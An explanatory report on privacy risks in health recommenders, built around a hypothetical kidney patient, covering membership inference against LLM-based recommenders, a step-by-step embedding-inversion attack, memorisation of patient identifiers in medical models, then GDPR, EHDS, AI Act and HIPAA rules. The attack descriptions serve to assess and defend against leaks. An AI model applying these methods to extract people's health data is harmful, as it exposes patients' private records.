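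The researchers tested this on Amazon music purchases, Last.fm listening data and MovieLens film ratings. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The highest AUC was 0.987, on the Amazon data. When the attacker imitated the wrong type of recommender, the AUC fell from 0.929 to 0.827 in one test but rose from 0.871 to 0.931 in another.

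These figures probably overstate the risk for a clinic. Non-members in the experiment received only the most popular items, so the attack mainly had to tell personal recommendations from generic ones. Ana's clinic gives personal suggestions even to patients who keep their data out of the pool. The researchers' defence confirms how much the attack depended on the difference between personal and generic recommendations. When they gave non-members a random selection from a larger set of popular items, the attack's performance fell by more than 12%, 33% or 41%, depending on the type of recommender.

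*Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the attack by removing the imitation. The attacker only checks whether a person's recommendations are closer to that person's own history or to generally popular items. This attack has the same weakness at a clinic where everyone receives personal suggestions. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) also warns that such indirect signals become unreliable when the attacker represents the items inaccurately.

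### Recommenders built on language models

A clinic could instead ask a language model for suggestions and include a few earlier patients' profiles and plans in the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. The model then follows these examples without further training, so the clinic can easily remove Ana's data later. But while the clinic uses her as an example, her data are in the same prompt as a stranger's question.

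*Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an outsider can tell whose data a recommender's prompt includes as examples. The attacker knows the target's history and some earlier recommendations made to the target, but can only send requests and read the replies. The study used six open models and data on films, books and beauty products, with examples from one to ten people in each prompt.

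Two attacks try to determine whether a target's example is in the prompt, and both did much better than guessing. In the first, the attacker submits the target's history and counts how many of the ten recommended items match the earlier recommendations. This worked best when the attacker required between six and ten matches. In the second, the attacker replaces part of the history with very different items. If the recommendations hardly change, the target's example is probably in the prompt.

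Asking the model directly whether it had seen such a user also worked well until the researchers told it not to answer those questions. That instruction and a separate program that checked the replies weakened the two subtler attacks in some tests but did not reliably stop them.

The matching attack still worked with ten examples in the prompt. The model can repeat one example almost unchanged, so being one of ten patients in a prompt does not protect Ana as well as being one of ten in an average would.

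The matching attack would probably be weaker on exercise plans than on films, because more matches would occur by chance. Two random lists of ten from the 3,700 films in the test data share 0.03 titles on average, while two random lists of ten from a menu of 30 activities share 3.3. The attacker also has to know Ana's history already, so a successful attack would reveal only that she is one of the examples. A newcomer who asked the model what suits a night-shift baker with kidney disease might learn more, but He and colleagues did not test that.

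Some developers train the language model further on users' histories instead of putting examples in the prompt. *Membership Inference Attack against Large Language Model-based Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that attacks that rely on an imitation recommender work less well on these systems. It proposes a more effective attack based on distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

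### Recovering text from embeddings

To match patients by what they wrote, a clinic can, as Clio does, convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The clinic might then delete the messages, keep the embeddings and believe it no longer holds any conversations.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested this belief. Their attacker has obtained stored embeddings, knows which model produced them and can use that model freely. The attack works as follows:

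1. The attacker trains a program on web passages and their embeddings, so that it learns to guess the text from the numbers.
2. The program guesses the text behind a stolen embedding.
3. The attacker converts the guess into an embedding and compares it with the stolen one.
4. A second program corrects the guess, and the attacker repeats the comparison up to five times.

The attack exactly recovered 47.4% of short health-related requests (60 to 80 characters), ignoring capitalization and spacing, when they were encoded with an OpenAI embedding model. It recovered 31.6% with a model from the French company Mistral and 14.8% with an older open model. For general requests, the OpenAI figure was 24.5%.

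The health texts were requests to a chatbot, not medical notes, and many probably followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of". Longer or more unusual messages may be harder to recover. But a message such as "I work nights as a baker and I have to keep my potassium low" is within the tested length, and even an inexact reconstruction could reveal the patient's job and diet.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents a method that doesn't require training a separate program for each embedding model. On Enron emails, the method recovered sensitive information at a rate above 80% for every embedding model tested. Ana's clinic should therefore protect embeddings as carefully as the messages, and delete both together.

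### Models trained on health records

A model can also store parts of its training data in its weights. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) further trained language models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. They left the identifiers in to measure what the models memorised.

The researchers gave a model the beginning of each training record and let it continue. Across 10,000 outputs, it reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. In a sample of 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the original records, the researchers found another 98 sensitive details, such as alcohol abuse and family relationships. Standard definitions of identifiers do not cover these details, and removing names beforehand would have left them in the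 records.

This test assumes the attacker already has part of the record, and the model copied more when given more of it. The model's output contained a run of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) copied from the record in 2.29% of cases when it was given the first 50 tokens, and in 28.17% when it was given the first 500. Without the extra training, the rates were 0% and 7.24%.

The training also raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 48.6% to 54.8%. Another model's accuracy peaked after seven passes through the data and then declined, while copying kept increasing. Stopping at the peak therefore protects patients without reducing accuracy, although the model was already copying considerably by then.

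Removing repeated passages is another common precaution, but *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Software that removes only exact copies misses near-duplicates. Ana's weekly chats could contain many of them, since she would mention her night work and her diet in slightly different words each time.

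Models trained on coded records, which list diagnoses, drugs and test results without free text, have leaked less. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a research collection of US hospital records. The model never reached their threshold for predicting a sensitive diagnosis when given only a patient's age. When given the patient's first 50 codes, it flagged 162 people for substance abuse and was right for 58% of them.

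Many of those predictions may be medically sound. A model that suggests HIV after an abnormal immune-cell count may have learned a general pattern without storing anything about the patient. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore changed identifying details such as age and prompted the model again. If the model stops predicting the diagnosis after a small change, it may have memorised one person. In their membership inference test, they found no significant difference between patients inside and outside the training data.

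Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, separated memorisation from medical knowledge more cleanly. They added a random label, A or B, to each patient's record before training. Nothing in a patient's history predicts the label, so a model that recovers it better than chance must have memorised something about that patient. With 228,508 patients, the AUC was 0.549 for people in the training data and 0.500, which is chance level, for others, so there was some memorisation, but it was weak. When they deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients, it recovered the labels almost perfectly.

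That second result matters more to Ana's clinic, which has only 201 participants. It means the clinic cannot rely on reassuring results from large hospital datasets and would have to test its own model. The result does not measure the risk for a carefully trained small model, because the researchers wanted theirs to memorise.

### Designs that use no other patients

The simplest way to stop a recommender from revealing other patients' data is to leave those data out. *ChatDiet* (Yang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2024) combines a "personal model" with a "population model". The personal model uses one person's food diary, sleep and activity to estimate how nutrients affect that person. The population model is a database of what foods contain, rather than a pool of patients, so one patient's data would never shape another's advice.

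To do this, ChatDiet needs much more data from each user. The case study used more than three years of records from one person, who logged meals in an app and wore a ring that tracked sleep and heart rate. A new user would not have this history. ChatDiet also sends the user's question and the estimated effects to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosts. These estimates, such as a vitamin's effect on deep sleep, are inferred data about the user's health.

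The reported success rate of 92% came from 400 requests for 100 simulated people. It measures whether the explanations agreed with the estimated effects, not whether anyone's health improved. In one case, the chatbot recommended almonds for sleep even though the estimated effect for that person was in the opposite direction.

*ShenNongDiet* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender for traditional Chinese medicinal meals, built from 3,376 recipes in a series of books. It uses no other patients' data, but it sends the user's question, such as "What can I eat with kidney disease if I work nights?", to an outside service. There, GPT-5.4 extracts the diseases, symptoms and other conditions from the question. A smaller model on the developers' own system then writes the answer.

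The paper's tests give an idea of how much accuracy would be lost by keeping the question in-house. The full system ranked a correct recipe first for 84.0% of 150 test questions. A version that searched only by similarity of meaning, which did not need GPT-5.4, did so for 61.3%. A local model might do the extraction well enough to close much of this gap, but the researchers did not test one. The recipe collection also contains only 98 links between a meal and people who should avoid it, so Ana would still need a separate check for potassium.

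| Design | Source of the suggestion | What another patient might learn | What an outside company receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neighbour table | Similar patients' records | Part of a neighbour's plan | Nothing, if the clinic runs the software itself |
| ChatDiet | The user's own data and a food database | Nothing about other users | The question and estimates about the user's health |
| ShenNongDiet | Recipe books | Nothing about other users | The question |

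### Federated learning

If a clinic does want to learn from other patients, federated learning lets it work with other clinics without pooling records. A central server sends the current model to each clinic. Each clinic trains it on its own patients and returns only the updated weights, and the server combines them:

w′ = Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the set of weights from clinic j, nⱼ is the number of patients at that clinic, and N is the total number of patients. The server sends out the new model w′, and the process repeats.

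Sharing totals instead of records does not make a simple average less accurate. Ten clinics with ten kidney patients each would get the same mean from their totals as from all 100 records combined. More complex models can lose a little accuracy when the data are not pooled. Micah Sheller and colleagues reported in 2020 that a model trained across ten institutions to outline brain tumours on scans reached 99% of the quality of one trained on pooled data. That result concerns images, and recommendations from small groups of unlike patients could lose more accuracy.

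The updates can also reveal the data used to compute them. Suppose Ana's phone trains a model that predicts her weekly walking time by multiplying her sleep and exercise by one weight each and adding a constant. If the prediction is 2 too low, the gradient of half the squared error is (−10, −2) for the two weights and −2 for the constant. Anyone who receives these numbers can divide (−10, −2) by −2 to get (5, 1), Ana's exact sleep and exercise values. An update based on many patients mixes their data, and cryptographic methods can limit the server to the total of all participants' updates.

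Neither precaution prevents the finished model from revealing what it has memorised. He et al. cite an attack on federated recommenders that can detect a single interaction, such as a user's rating of one film, although the attacker needs access to the model's internals.

### Noisy suggestions

The clinic can also add noise to the suggestions, using differential privacy as it would for published averages. Suppose the software counts which activity each of the ten nearest patients does, and seven swim while three cycle. If one patient's record is removed, the next nearest patient takes their place, so the two totals change by at most 2 combined. With ε set to 1, the software adds Laplace noise with a scale of 2 to each total and suggests the activity with the higher result.

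The chance that the noise reverses the order is:

P = ¼ (2 + d/b) e^(−d/b)

Here d is the lead of the more popular activity and b is the scale of the noise.

| Nearest patients counted | Votes for swimming and cycling | Chance of suggesting cycling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 38% |
| 10 | 7 and 3 | 14% |
| 30 | 21 and 9 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 70 and 30 | Almost zero |

The protection is the same in every row and holds even if nine of the ten neighbours are fake. But in a programme of 201 patients, the nearest 100 are about half of those enrolled, so a suggestion based on them is barely personalised. Large services can avoid this trade-off more easily. Frank McSherry and Ilya Mironov showed in 2009 that several leading methods for predicting Netflix ratings could include differential privacy without a significant loss of accuracy. They had data from about 480,000 customers.

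Each new answer weakens the protection, as repeated reports do. The clinic would have to store its first answer to each profile and limit how many profiles one person can try.

*ReuseKNN* (2022) reduces the loss of accuracy by using the same few neighbours for many people. It adds noise to those neighbours' data and leaves everyone else's unprotected, because the software rarely uses it. That may be reasonable for ordinary film viewers, but an unusual patient like Ana would seldom be anyone's neighbour. Her data would probably be unprotected, and Rui could still find out her plan by entering a profile that matches hers.

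## What European law requires

Ana's clinic needs legal permission to run its recommender, even if it protects the data well. If the clinic is in Lisbon, the GDPR requires it to determine who is responsible for the data, find legal grounds for each use, assess the risks and respond when patients exercise their rights. Other EU laws add rules on AI and on research access to health records.

### Who is responsible for the data

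The clinic is the controller, and the chatbot's supplier is normally its processor. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a written contract under which the supplier must follow the clinic's instructions, let the clinic approve or object to subcontractors, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If the supplier also uses Ana's chats to improve a product for other customers, it becomes the controller for that use and needs its own legal grounds.

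A wellness company that sells coaching directly to the public is a controller from the start. It is less clear whether the bakery is one. In Wirtschaftsakademie (C-210/16, 2018), a German training company ran a Facebook page and received anonymous statistics about its visitors. The Court of Justice held the company jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting the visitors' data, partly because it had helped to choose what the statistics measured. If the bakery asks the clinic to report adherence by shift, it may likewise become a joint controller of that analysis, even if it sees only totals. An employer that only pays for the service probably does not become a joint controller.

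### Two legal grounds for each use

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. The relevant ones here are consent, a contract with the person, a public task and legitimate interests. An organisation can rely on legitimate interests if it needs the data for a lawful aim and the person's interests do not outweigh that aim. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks.

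Health data also need an exception under Article 9. The Court confirmed in ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst (C-667/21, 2023) that an exception does not replace the legal basis, so the clinic needs both. The likeliest combinations are:

| Use of Ana's data | Article 6 basis | Article 9 exception |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching Ana at a private clinic | Contract | Healthcare |
| Coaching Ana at a public clinic | Public task | Healthcare |
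| Keeping her row to advise other patients | Consent | Explicit consent, unless a specific law allows the use |
| A university study | Public task or consent | Research under a specific law, or explicit consent |
| Coaching by a wellness company | Contract | Explicit consent |
| Sending her named label to the bakery | Probably none | Probably none |

The healthcare exception, Article 9(2)(h), covers data that a provider needs for diagnosis, treatment or the management of health services. The provider must act under EU or national law or under a contract with a health professional, and someone bound by professional secrecy must be responsible for the data. An exercise coach who works under a doctor's responsibility can meet the secrecy condition, but a wellness company whose coaches have no duty of secrecy normally has to ask for explicit consent instead.

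The clinic could argue that the exception also lets it keep Ana's row for other patients' care, because Article 9(2)(h) does not specify whose care the data must serve. This is a serious argument for a public health service if national law requires it to learn from its records. It is weaker for a private clinic that relies on its contract with Ana, because the contract covers only her own coaching, which the clinic can provide without keeping her data in the pool. Member states may also add their own conditions for health data, so the answer could differ between a clinic in Berlin and one in Lisbon.

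Research has a separate exception, but it applies only if an EU or national law allows the use and provides safeguards for the people whose data is used.

The employer has the fewest options. Article 9 allows some uses of health data that employment law requires, and it allows occupational doctors to assess whether somebody can work. In ZQ, a German medical service had assessed whether one of its own employees was fit for work. The Court accepted the healthcare exception because the service was acting as a medical assessor and not as the man's employer. A bakery does not have that medical role. It may receive a doctor's conclusion that Ana should not lift heavy sacks, but that does not entitle it to her adherence label.

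### Using old records for a new purpose

Much of Ana's medical record dates from before the coaching programme. The GDPR lets a controller reuse data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists what the clinic has to consider: the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the consequences for the patient, and safeguards such as encryption. If the clinic originally relied on consent, it generally has to ask again.

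Checking Ana's meal suggestions against her kidney diagnosis is closely linked to her treatment, so it is very likely compatible with the purpose for which the diagnosis was collected. Using the diagnosis to choose suggestions for strangers is harder to justify, because the data are sensitive and she gains nothing from it. Giving the diagnosis to her employer would almost certainly be incompatible.

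The Court applied the test to a technical use in Digi (C-77/21, 2022). A Hungarian internet provider copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault, then forgot to delete the copy, and a hacker later accessed it. The Court held that testing and repairing the customer database could be compatible with the original purpose, but that the company could not keep the copy after it had finished. By the same reasoning, the clinic could probably use its current patients' data to test whether it needs a feature such as night work, if it deletes the test copy afterwards.

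Under the GDPR, scientific research with proper safeguards is presumed to be compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected. The university still needs an Article 9 exception to process health data, because the presumption does not provide one.

### The impact assessment

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of data that is likely to put people at high risk, which expressly includes large-scale use of health data. A programme with 201 patients may not be large-scale, but it could still need an assessment. The European regulators' guidelines list nine warning signs and advise an assessment if a project shows two or more. Ana's programme shows at least four: it scores people, uses sensitive data, combines datasets and involves patients, who are in a weak position to refuse.

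The assessment must describe the system, explain why each use is necessary, identify the risks to patients and set out what the clinic will do about them. A useful assessment would cover the ways this system could expose somebody. For example, the clinic could calculate how much a new member changes a published average, or enrol a test patient with Ana's sleep and exercise figures and see whose plan the system returns. If the remaining risk is high, the clinic must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more for a complex case.

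### Access, objection and erasure

Ana can ask for a copy of her data, and the clinic normally has a month to reply. In FT v DW (C-307/22, 2023), the Court held that a patient who suspected a mistake in his dental treatment was entitled to a free first copy of his records and did not have to explain why he wanted it. Ana's copy should include the label "low adherence", because the Court treats opinions and assessments about a person as that person's data. In Österreichische Post (C-154/21, 2023), the Court also held that people can generally ask for the actual names of the recipients of their data, so the clinic should name its chatbot supplier instead of writing "technology partners". The copy should not name Carla or Ben, because it must not harm other people's rights.

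If the label is wrong because Ana was asleep when the chatbot asked about her walk, she can have it corrected. The bakery also has duties towards Nuno, the colleague who never joined. An organisation that gets data about a person from another source normally has to tell that person within a month. If the manager files a note that Nuno is a "sick-leave risk", Nuno should therefore be told without having to ask, although a manager who writes such notes may not disclose them.

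Whether Ana can object depends on the clinic's legal basis for using her data. If the clinic relies on a public task or on legitimate interests, she can object for reasons related to her own situation. The clinic must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. If it relies on a contract, she has no right to object and can only end the coaching. So a patient of a public clinic may have a right that a patient of a private clinic lacks, even though the software processes their data in the same way.

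The right to erasure also has limits. The clinic must delete data it no longer needs, data it used unlawfully and data it no longer has any legal ground to use. But it may keep what the law on medical records requires it to keep, and a research team may keep data if deleting it would seriously damage the study.

### When a suggestion counts as an automated decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. If the decision uses health data, the clinic can rely only on explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The healthcare exception is not enough, so a clinic that can lawfully use Ana's records for care may still be forbidden to let software alone decide on that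 care.

In CoachAI, Fadhil's design for such a programme, the software sends its suggestions to a human coach. Article 22 may still apply, because in SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023) the Court looked at what the human actually did. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. If only the bank's final step had counted, the woman could not have obtained an explanation from either party, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

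Under the ruling, the outcome for Ana's clinic depends on how much real influence the coach has. If she accepts the software's first suggestion for 198 of the 201 participants, she may be approving suggestions without reading them, or the suggestions may be good. The clinic could find out by adding a few unsuitable suggestions to her list and checking, before anything reaches a patient, whether she rejects them. The coach also needs the time, information and authority to choose something else. Even a careful coach cannot reconsider an activity that the software removed before she saw the list.

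Whether Article 22 applies also depends on how much the decision affects Ana. Choosing between swimming and cycling matters far less than being refused a loan, so most exercise suggestions probably fall outside the article even with no coach involved. There is a stronger case for applying it to a diet suggestion that could raise the potassium in her blood. The case would be clearest if a "low adherence" label automatically ended her appointments with a dietitian, or if the bakery relied on the label to refuse her a bonus. No court has yet applied SCHUFA to health coaching.

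Where Article 22 does apply, Ana can demand that a person review the decision. She can also ask for an explanation, and Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 2025) settled what it must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It said that a mathematical formula would not be enough, and suggested that a company might instead explain how different data would have changed the result. If the company considers the details a trade secret, it must give them to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

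K-means suits this kind of explanation. With the centroids at (5, 2) and (8, 6), and Ana at (5, 1), the clinic could tell her: "If you exercised for more than about 5.1 hours a week and slept as you do now, the software would have put you in the other group." This follows from setting the two squared distances equal:

(e − 2)² = (5 − 8)² + (e − 6)², which gives e = 5.125

Here, e is her weekly exercise in hours. A clinic that uses a neural network would have to search for such a statement by trial and error, and might find several true ones.

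### When a trained model is itself personal data

If a model contains personal data, the GDPR's duties apply to the model as well as to the records behind it. The EDPB addressed this in its Opinion 28/2024, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. It rejected the view that a trained model is always anonymous because it consists only of numbers. A model is anonymous if two things are insignificantly likely for every person in the training data, given all the means that somebody might reasonably use:

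1. Somebody extracts that person's data from the model itself.
2. Somebody obtains that person's data, on purpose or by accident, by asking the model questions.

The developer has to document why both conditions hold. The Opinion lists evidence regulators may look for, including careful selection of the training data, differential privacy, and tests against membership inference and other attacks.

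A nearest-neighbour recommender fails because it stores the patients' rows. Centroids of large groups may pass, but the centroid of Ana's group of three would not, because a change in the average can reveal one member's exact values. The clinic would need to run its own tests on a neural network, such as planting random labels in patient records to detect memorisation, as Stibbe and colleagues did.

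Under the Opinion, an authority can fine a developer that trained a model unlawfully, order it to delete the data or, in serious cases, order it to delete the model. A clinic that buys a model should make reasonable enquiries about how the developer obtained the training data. But if the finished model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the developer's earlier breach does not make the clinic's use unlawful. The Opinion does not cover the rules on health data, so a developer with a convincing case for legitimate interests would still need an Article 9 exception.

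### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327) creates a common procedure for secondary use, which means using health data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. It entered into force in March 2025, but its main rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029. The rules for genomic data and some other categories, including data on behaviour and living conditions that affect health, apply from 26 March 2031.

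Under these rules, a university that wants records from many clinics will proceed as follows:

1. It applies to a national health data access body and explains its purpose and the data it needs.
2. The access body checks the purpose against the permitted list and normally decides within three months of receiving a complete application.
3. If it grants a permit, the clinics have to supply the data. The researchers receive them in anonymous form, or in pseudonymised form if they have shown that anonymous data would not be enough.
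4. The researchers work in a secure computing environment and may take out only results that contain no personal data.

Clinics with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover do not have to take part unless their country decides otherwise. Companies that make wellness apps must take part, although countries may set stricter conditions for data from those apps.

The permitted purposes include health research, training and testing algorithms, and improving one person's care with data about others. The last purpose describes Ana's recommender almost exactly, so a group of clinics could apply to build one from national records. Under the rule on results, the clinics could probably export averages for large groups, but a nearest-neighbour table would have to stay in the secure environment because it contains individual patients' records.

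The Regulation forbids using the data to make decisions that harm a person or a group, to set worse terms for jobs, insurance or loans, to advertise, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco. The ban on harming groups goes further than the GDPR, under which Ana and Nuno could do little about a bakery that stopped training its night shift. But the ban covers only data obtained through an access body, so it would not apply to totals that the clinic sent directly to the bakery.

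People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. Opting out keeps Ana's data out of permits that an access body grants afterwards, but not out of earlier ones. Countries may also let public bodies override her opt-out for certain important purposes under strict conditions. Opting out doesn't remove her from her own clinic's recommender, where the GDPR still applies.

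### When the AI Act treats the system as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. The EU amended it in 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Under the new dates, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III have to comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

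| System | High-risk? | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Coaching software sold to help manage kidney disease | Very likely, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Wellness app that suggests exercise to the general public | Generally not | No high-risk duties |
| Software that uses health labels to judge staff or assign shifts | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that decides for a public body who may receive a health service | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
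| Software that uses patient groups to price health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |

Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating or monitoring a disease. It is high-risk under the AI Act if it also needs an assessment by an outside body, which EU law generally requires for software that informs decisions about treatment. A maker can't avoid this merely by adding a human coach. In Snitem (C-329/16, 2017), the Court held that a program which checked prescriptions against a patient's data for dangerous combinations was a medical device, even though it only informed the doctor. The check that stops a high-potassium salt substitute from reaching Ana could therefore help to bring the whole product under medical device law, which gives companies a perverse incentive to leave it out.

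A maker can sometimes show that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk because it performs only a minor task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, which includes sorting patients or workers by their personal data. Lewis Silkin adds that makers who claim the exemption must still register the system in an EU database, a duty the Commission had tried to abolish.

The maker of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can supervise it. The clinic has to follow the maker's instructions and assign trained staff to supervise the system. A duty to ensure that users can tell they are talking to a machine already applies to any chatbot, high-risk or not, and has done so since August 2026. CoachAI's phrase "your virtual physician" comes close to breaching that duty.

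The amended Act also lets organisations use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they meet further conditions. A clinic could use this rule to check whether its recommender works worse for patients of one ethnic group, but not to add ethnicity to everyone's profile to try to improve its suggestions.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. Its amendments to the AI Act are now law, but its changes to the GDPR are still a proposal. The member states agreed on their position on the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) but have yet to negotiate with Parliament.

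The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The Council kept the existing definition and instead added an Article 25a on pseudonymised data. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) links the decision to keep the definition to warnings from the EU's data protection regulators. Under Article 25a, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, pseudonymised data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people in them, but would become personal again if that party passed them to somebody who can. Processors would remain under the GDPR in every case. Because the article largely codifies the ruling in EDPS v SRB, little would change for Ana's clinic or its supplier.

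The more disputed addition, Article 88bis, allows an organisation to use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. The member states had opposed this only months before. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that their draft of 15 April rejected the Commission's version.

Health data would get a separate, narrower rule. As Cornelißen describes the text, AI training data may contain sensitive data only incidentally and as a residue, and a company may not collect sensitive data on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them. If deletion is technically impossible, it must keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

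This rule would not help Ana's clinic train a model on intake conversations, because the clinic asks for health data deliberately. The same should be true of a supplier that wants to train on the clinic's chats. The rule is harder to apply to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Its maker does not ask users about their health, but so many of them bring it up that it is difficult to call the data incidental.

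The Council argues that clearer and simpler rules cost businesses less. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister quoted by White, said the measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". Another argument for the new article is legal certainty. Developers often rely on legitimate interests already, but Cornelißen notes that lawyers disagree about whether they may. On this view, the article would mainly settle that dispute rather than create a new power.

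By contrast, the privacy organisation noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues in *AI* (2026) that the provision would make almost any use of personal data lawful as long as AI is involved. This would include chats and posts from decades ago and data about people who were never a company's customers. It expects the largest American firms to gain most because they hold the most data. It also objects that the Commission did not assess the effects on fundamental rights, and it considers the safeguards empty because they repeat existing duties.

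The main disagreement is whether a company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people whose data it uses. noyb believes the text assumes that the company's interests prevail. Cornelißen concludes that the weighing is still required, because the new article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interests, which includes it. Cornelißen's reading seems better, and it leaves the ban on using health data in place. But noyb has a point about practice, since a company will start any dispute in a stronger position if the law names its use of data as an example of a legitimate interest.

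They also differ on the right to object. If Cornelißen is right that it would apply to every use of personal data in AI, whatever the legal basis, the safeguard would add some protection. Ana could object even where a private clinic relies on its contract with her, which she cannot do today.

Smaller changes would also affect patients and workers. Organisations would have to report a data breach to the authority only if it is likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. A leak of Ana's transcript would very likely still have to be reported. Organisations could also refuse unfounded or excessive access requests more easily. This matters most at work, where Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights. For Nuno, such a request may be the only way to find the manager's note. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki,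 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU.

Parliament has not adopted a position. Its members disagree widely on the direction and have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, which noyb's *Ranking* (2026) scores by their effect on privacy. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects a common position in February 2027. He reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, although noyb counts Germany among the supporters of the AI provision. Rudl says Germany objected to cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote does not show that it opposes Article 88bis. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text, Ana's clinic has to follow the GDPR as it stands.

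## What United States law requires

If Ana's clinic is in Chicago, the law that protects her potassium reading depends on who holds it. Her clinic has one copy, and the contractor that runs its chatbot has another. If she uploads her record to a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT, the company that runs it has a third.

| Holder | What binds it | Can it group her with others without her signature? | Can she sue under that law? |
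|---|---|---|---|
| Her clinic | HIPAA | Yes, to provide or improve care | No |
| The clinic's contractor | HIPAA and its contract with the clinic | Yes, for the clinic's purposes | No |
| A consumer chatbot | Its own promises, federal consumer law and state law | Often, unless it has promised not to or a state requires consent | In some states |

### What the clinic may do without authorisation

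Under HIPAA, a clinic can use patients' records for its own treatment, payment and "health care operations" without an authorisation, the signed form required for most other uses. Clustering patients can count as treatment or operations, depending on its purpose. eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* currently defines treatment as providing, coordinating or managing health care. It defines operations to include quality assessment, developing treatment protocols and "population-based activities relating to improving health or reducing health care costs".

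The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which wrote the rule, distinguished treatment from operations in commentary that appears in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. Disease management is treatment when a provider delivers it to a particular patient, but analysing many patients' records to develop a protocol is operations. Finding Ana's nearest neighbours to choose an activity for her is therefore treatment, while studying all 201 participants to learn which activities suit poor sleepers is operations. The clinic needs no authorisation for either.

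The clinic also doesn't need Ana's authorization to keep her row in the pool for other patients. A private clinic in Lisbon would normally need her consent for this use. HHS accepts that a provider may use one patient's information to treat another. Ana can ask the clinic to leave her out, but it can refuse. The minimum necessary standard still limits how much of her record goes into the recommender.

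Under HIPAA, patients can see, and ask to correct, any record the clinic uses to make decisions about them, which very likely includes the label "low adherence". HIPAA also gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, but only if a mental health professional writes them about a counselling session and keeps them apart from the rest of the record. Ana's messages to the bot about feeling low don't qualify.

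This general permission does not cover research. Measuring whether coaching lowers patients' blood pressure counts as operations if the clinic does it to improve the programme, but as research if the main aim is "generalizable knowledge", as it would be for the university. For research, the university needs each patient's authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or an agreement covering a "limited data set", which leaves out names and other direct identifiers but can keep dates and towns. It needs none of these if the data pass Safe Harbor or Expert Determination.

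Under HIPAA, whether a recommendation counts as marketing depends largely on whether someone pays the clinic to make it. If a swimming pool pays the clinic to recommend its classes, the clinic needs Ana's authorisation before the chatbot sends her the recommendation. Without the payment, the same message counts as part of her care and needs no authorisation. HIPAA exempts face-to-face conversations, so the coach could recommend the pool in person even if the pool had paid. The clinic would also need Ana's authorisation to sell her record.

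### When the contractor needs an agreement

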